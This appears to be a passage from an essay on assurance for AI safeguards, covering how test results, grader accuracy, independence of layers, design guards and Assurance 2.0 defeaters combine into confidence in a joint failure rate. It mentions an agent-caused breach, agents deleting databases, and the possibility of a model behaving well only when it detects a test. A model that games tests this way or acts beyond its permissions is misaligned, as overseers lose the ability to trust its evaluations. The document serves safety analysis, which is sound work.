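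Incident reports can reveal harms that no internal reviewer sees, as Hugging Face's disclosure did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to systematically log agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out or review these investigations. Legal reporting duties may not cover every system. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the July breach, which OpenAI used only internally.

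Reports are also incomplete. Waymo's comparison assumes that about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, and adjusts the human rate to account for them. A developer of AI safeguards would need a similar estimate of how many joint failures go unreported. If half do, the limit on their rate doubles, as it does when a grader misses half of them. The owner of a deleted database will probably notice and complain, so a high share of those failures may be reported. A person who gets help with building a weapon has a strong reason not to report it, so a year without reports would place almost no limit on how often that happens.

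## Which claims in a safety case need more than test results

Suppose a developer runs 3 million demands through the whole stack and finds no joint failure. The developer can then claim in the safety case, with 95% confidence, that the safeguards fail together on fewer than 1 in a million demands, but only if several other claims are also true.

| Claim | What tests contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
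|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious harm | An occasional surprise | A systematic search for hazards |
| The test demands resemble real ones | A failure rate for each kind of demand tested | Evidence of how common each kind is, and a limit on the share of unknown kinds |
| The grader recognises joint failures | The share of planted failures that it catches | A reason to think that real failures resemble the planted ones |
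| The layers do not depend on each other too much | A count of shared misses | An argument from the design, if there are too few tests of the whole stack |
| The system stays the same | A comparison of versions on the same demands | Control over changes, and over whatever builds up during use |
| The system behaves the same outside tests | A comparison with similar real cases | Evidence of what drives the model's behaviour, or a layer that does not depend on it |

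Tests help very little in choosing which harms a safety case should cover. If nobody has thought of an agent pasting customers' records into a public bug report, the test set doesn't include that case and the grader isn't told to flag it. Engineers look for missing harms with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could hurt somebody. One common method is to ask of each output what might happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that for AI, engineers may also have to ask what happens if the output is a lie.

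In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents in modern aircraft have come from the safety requirements, and none from engineers failing to check systems properly against them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

The claim about dependence matters only when the developer tests the layers separately and multiplies the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they think it is very difficult to work out by how much or to show that diversity helps in a particular case.

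Freezing the model is not enough to keep the system the same. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that stored state and exposure to attackers can make a system's future operation differ from its tests. For example, an agent that keeps notes between sessions may behave differently after six months, even if nobody has updated it.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose there is a 99% chance that all these claims are true, in which case the joint failure rate is 1 in a million. If any of them is false, the rate is 1 in 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for combining the two cases:

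P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

If a safety argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and the harmful event has a probability of one in a million when the argument is sound and one in a thousand when it is wrong, the event's overall probability is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even if further tests reduced the first term to zero, the overall probability would still be 10 in a million.

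Tests can remove some kinds of doubt. If the stack of safeguards failed on 1 in 1,000 tests, a run of 10,000 would almost certainly reveal it. But the stack will pass every test if the grader cannot recognise the failures, or if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. If there is a 1% chance that one of these is true, passing more tests will not reduce it.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Failure rate if it is wrong | Overall failures per million demands |
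|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1,001 |

To get the overall rate down to 1 in a million, the developer would need something like a tested rate of 1 in 2 million and only 0.05% doubt.

A doubt of 1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Most of those errors were probably harmless, but serious flaws do not always lead to a retraction. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive safety analyses behind claims of very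 rare accidents often turn out to be wrong, and that human wickedness is not the explanation.

When the claimed rate is 1 in a million, doubt about the argument raises the overall estimate, because almost any other rate is higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true rate is lower.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the problem has no solution. One reply is that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their flaws are unrelated, both are wrong only 1 time in 10,000. Developers multiply the failure rates of safeguard layers in the same way, and both calculations can be wrong if the failures are related. For example, if a statistical test and a red-team exercise use the same grader, its blind spots would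 mislead both.

The calculation also needs a failure rate for the case where the argument is wrong, and the assessor may have no idea what that is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, take the worst case, in which the system then fails on every demand. If the assessor has doubt x that the rate is below y, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

x + y − xy

Suppose a system must fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and the assessor has an argument that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. By this formula, the assessor needs to be 99.91% confident in that argument. For a requirement of 1 in a million, an argument for 1 in 10 million would need 99.99991% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a requirement of 1 in 100,000, which needs more than 99.999% confidence. They doubt that real experts would ever express so much confidence, and nobody would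 believe an expert who did.

An upper limit on the failure rate can greatly reduce the confidence an argument needs. If the assessor is certain that the true rate is at most 100 times the claimed 1 in 10 million, the required confidence falls from 99.99991% to about 91%. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such limits are hard to defend, but records of deployed systems may provide one for harms that people would surely report, such as the deletion of 250 databases a day.

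People can easily overlook how much their own doubts raise the failure rate they should expect. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a safety function after a presentation, further information and a group discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. Yet the average failure rate implied by their answers was about 1 in 100, because the small chance of a much worse rate raised the average.

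### Designing a system that needs less trust

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants get most of their confidence from understanding how a system works and why it should contain few or no faults, and tests add to that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, the same testing gives only an even chance of another n failure-free hours.

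Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to argue that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend designing the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned parts. They would surround the AI with guards, simpler components that check its actions as it runs. A guard that uses machine learning would itself have a simpler guard, and the last guard would be conventional software that engineers can analyse fully. They contrast this with making the model itself trustworthy through training, internal guardrails and evaluation.

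A design argument can make some of the claims in the table unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Pointing out that the core does not contain enough fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel together in a dangerous arrangement. Similarly, if an agent's account has no permission to delete production data, it does not matter whether the agent recognises tests. The developer still has to show that the permission check is correct, and the bound for a possibly perfect layer applies to that claim.

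Some harms need a more complex guard. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a self-driving car's guard may need machine learning to see other vehicles. A guard that stops a model from helping with weapons has to understand the answer it is checking, so it probably has to be a language model or another learned classifier. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that training can suppress harmful outputs only imperfectly, because a model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare.

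That is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but training may still be useful as a layer. For harms that no simple guard can recognise, the developer has few other options, and improving the model may help more than adding another classifier that misses the same cases. The case for external guards is strongest for agents, because their actions pass through permissions and networks that the developer controls.

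### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have also developed a stricter way to write safety cases, which they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen existing methods work poorly when engineers applied them to autonomous systems that use machine learning. Like older safety cases, an Assurance 2.0 case is a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. The main difference is that each step must be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be too. Any condition that a step relies on appears as a separate "side-claim".

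The method also separates what someone measured from what they conclude from it. For example, they may have measured that the stack handled 3 million test demands and the grader reported no joint failure, but the useful claim is that the stack fails on fewer than 1 real demand in a million. Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of statistical testing, and most of the rows in the table are side-claims of that inference.

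Assessors then ask how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, mention a measure for this:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

How strongly 3 million tests without a failure support a safety claim depends on the alternative to that claim. If the alternative is a stack of safeguards that fails on 1 demand in 100,000, in tests as well as in use, the clean run is very strong evidence for the claim, because such a stack would almost certainly have failed at least once. If the alternative is a model that behaves well only in tests, the clean run is almost no evidence, because it is about as likely whether the claim is true or false.

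A defeater is a specific doubt about any part of the case. For example, a reviewer might write, "The grader misses the same harmful commands as the judge." Until someone resolves this defeater, the grading claim and every claim that depends on it, including the main one, count as unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence or change the system, perhaps by using human graders for a sample. If doubt remains, the developer can accept it only after showing that the risk is negligible. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each decision, especially when a developer dismisses a doubt, so that reviewers can check them.

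The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one that no credible new information would overturn. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess progress towards it by examining the logic, the probabilities, the challenges from critics and the remaining risks. Critics may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. These measures are meant to guard against complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main hazards in assurance.

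In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that a developer's own team look for defeaters first, then colleagues who did not write the case, then outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence are both biased but correct each other. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said they found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

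Reviewers can resolve only the doubts that somebody raises. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem in a safety case for cyber misuse. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so the case relied on monitoring to detect new attacks after release, but the monitoring might miss them. To accept that doubt, the developer has to assess the risk from the same unknown attacks that made monitoring necessary.

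### Combining confidence in many claims

Barrett and colleagues took one part of that cyber case and tried to calculate how much confidence it deserved. Its claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This required monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five days, and the developer to shut the system down within one more day. Including the side-claims, the argument had seven components.

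Two methods from Assurance 2.0 combine confidence in each component into confidence in the overall claim. One multiplies the confidence values, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts about the components, which gives a lower limit on confidence however the doubts are related. With illustrative confidence values of 60% to 90%, multiplying gave about 17% confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero.

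Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the claim and found that, by either method, each of the seven components needed about 99.3%. A full safety case has many more components, and 95% might be far too low for a catastrophic harm. They thought 99.3% would be extremely difficult to achieve for any component, because cyber misuse involves many complex social and technical factors and nobody fully understands frontier AI systems.

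Some of this pessimism comes from the methods, because every added claim lowers the result. A thorough case can therefore score worse than a careless one that leaves its assumptions unstated. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, published in December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. They now choose a calculation based on why a step is supported by several claims.

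If two kinds of evidence support the same claim and are independent, the doubts that each leaves can be multiplied. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The remaining doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%. If an assessor is only 90% confident that the two are independent, the combined confidence drops to 89.5%. This is lower than the figure for testing alone because the formula gives the evidence no credit if the two are not independent. An assessor who knows nothing about independence can safely use the higher of the two original figures, 95%.

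If the claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. The older methods still suit some arguments in which every part must succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the seven-day claim that Barrett and colleagues studied.

The claims behind a joint failure rate are of this last kind, because the bound can fail if any one of them is false. If the developer has 99% confidence in each of the six claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. At 6%, if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 whenever a claim is false, the overall rate would be about 61 in a million. Keeping the chance of a false claim to 0.05% would take about 99.992% confidence in each.

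This treats each claim as simply true or false, which is too crude for some of them. A grader that misses a tenth of joint failures does not ruin the result. The developer can often do better by making a weaker claim and building the weakness into the calculation:

1. The stack handles 10 million test demands without a recorded joint failure, giving a 95% bound of 0.3 per million.
2. The developer claims only that the grader catches at least half of joint failures, which doubles the bound to 0.6.
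3. The developer claims only that kinds of demand missing from the tests make up at most 2 in 10 million real demands. If the stack missed them all, they would add 0.2, bringing the total to 0.8 per million.

The stack still meets the target, and we can be much more confident that a grader catches half of joint failures than that it catches them all. Barrett and colleagues discuss the same choice between a strong claim held with little confidence and a weaker one held with more. This approach works where an error has a limited effect. It does not help with a model that might behave well in every test but not in deployment, because no margin covers that case. The limit on kinds of demand missing from the tests also still needs evidence from outside them.

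### What AI companies publish

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby reported finding no mention of guards, diversity or defence in depth in any of the company or national safety frameworks they had examined. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, and on adjusting the model itself when it did something harmful, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

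OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes defence in depth only qualitatively. Its list of layers gives a reason to expect that one failure will not be enough to cause harm, but it does not give a joint failure rate. Such a list also may not describe the protection on a particular system, as the July 2026 incident showed when two of the layers were not running.

Anthropic has published more figures, but the 11% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier covers only one layer, and the results of public attacks on the company's constitutional classifiers do not measure a rate per demand in ordinary use. None of these figures was calculated by multiplying miss rates, so none depends on layers failing independently. A reader who multiplied them to estimate how often layers fail together would be assuming independence.

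Published frameworks also tend to lack a numerical limit on risk. Without one, nobody can say whether an 11% miss rate is good enough, or how much the other layers have to contribute. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining "unacceptable risk" as more than a stated probability of losing more than a stated amount of money or number of lives. With such a definition, the developer would at least know which failure rate the tests need to support.

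### Whether numbers make safety claims better

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that assessing risk properly requires putting a number on confidence. British safety regulation requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Two of these researchers belonged to a group that recommended a similar rule for confidence in the nuclear industry, that an assessor should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a claim is true. The industry had not adopted the rule by 2007.

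Stating a probability as a number can reveal disagreements that would go unnoticed in words. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba. Similarly, one reader of a company's report may take "low risk" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

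Numerical risk estimates can give false confidence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had serious worries about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that took too little account of unknowns. Graydon and Holloway think such figures give a false sense of precision, and they have published examples in which earlier methods produce implausible results. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

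Choosing the numbers more systematically does not fully answer the critics. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate probabilities for a safety case, using a procedure designed for human experts. They value the method because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

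The critics' objection applies much more strongly to numbers that express judgements than to counts. Anyone with the records can check a count such as "no joint failures in 3 million demands", but no experiment will show whether "95% confidence that we have thought of every serious harm" should have been 80%. Bishop and colleagues think that expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role in safety cases, because some uncertainty always remains. Barrett and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, would use numerical judgements mainly to compare arguments and to see which doubts matter most, and would not treat the final figure as a reliable measure of confidence.

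Rough judgements of how likely an assumption is to be false can be enough to reject a claim. If a false assumption would raise the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, a claim of 1 in a million requires the chance of a false assumption to be below 0.1%. Experts may disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 5%, but both figures are too high to support the claim. A developer defending the claim must explain why the chance is at least ten times lower than 1%, or change the system so that a false assumption would raise the failure rate less.
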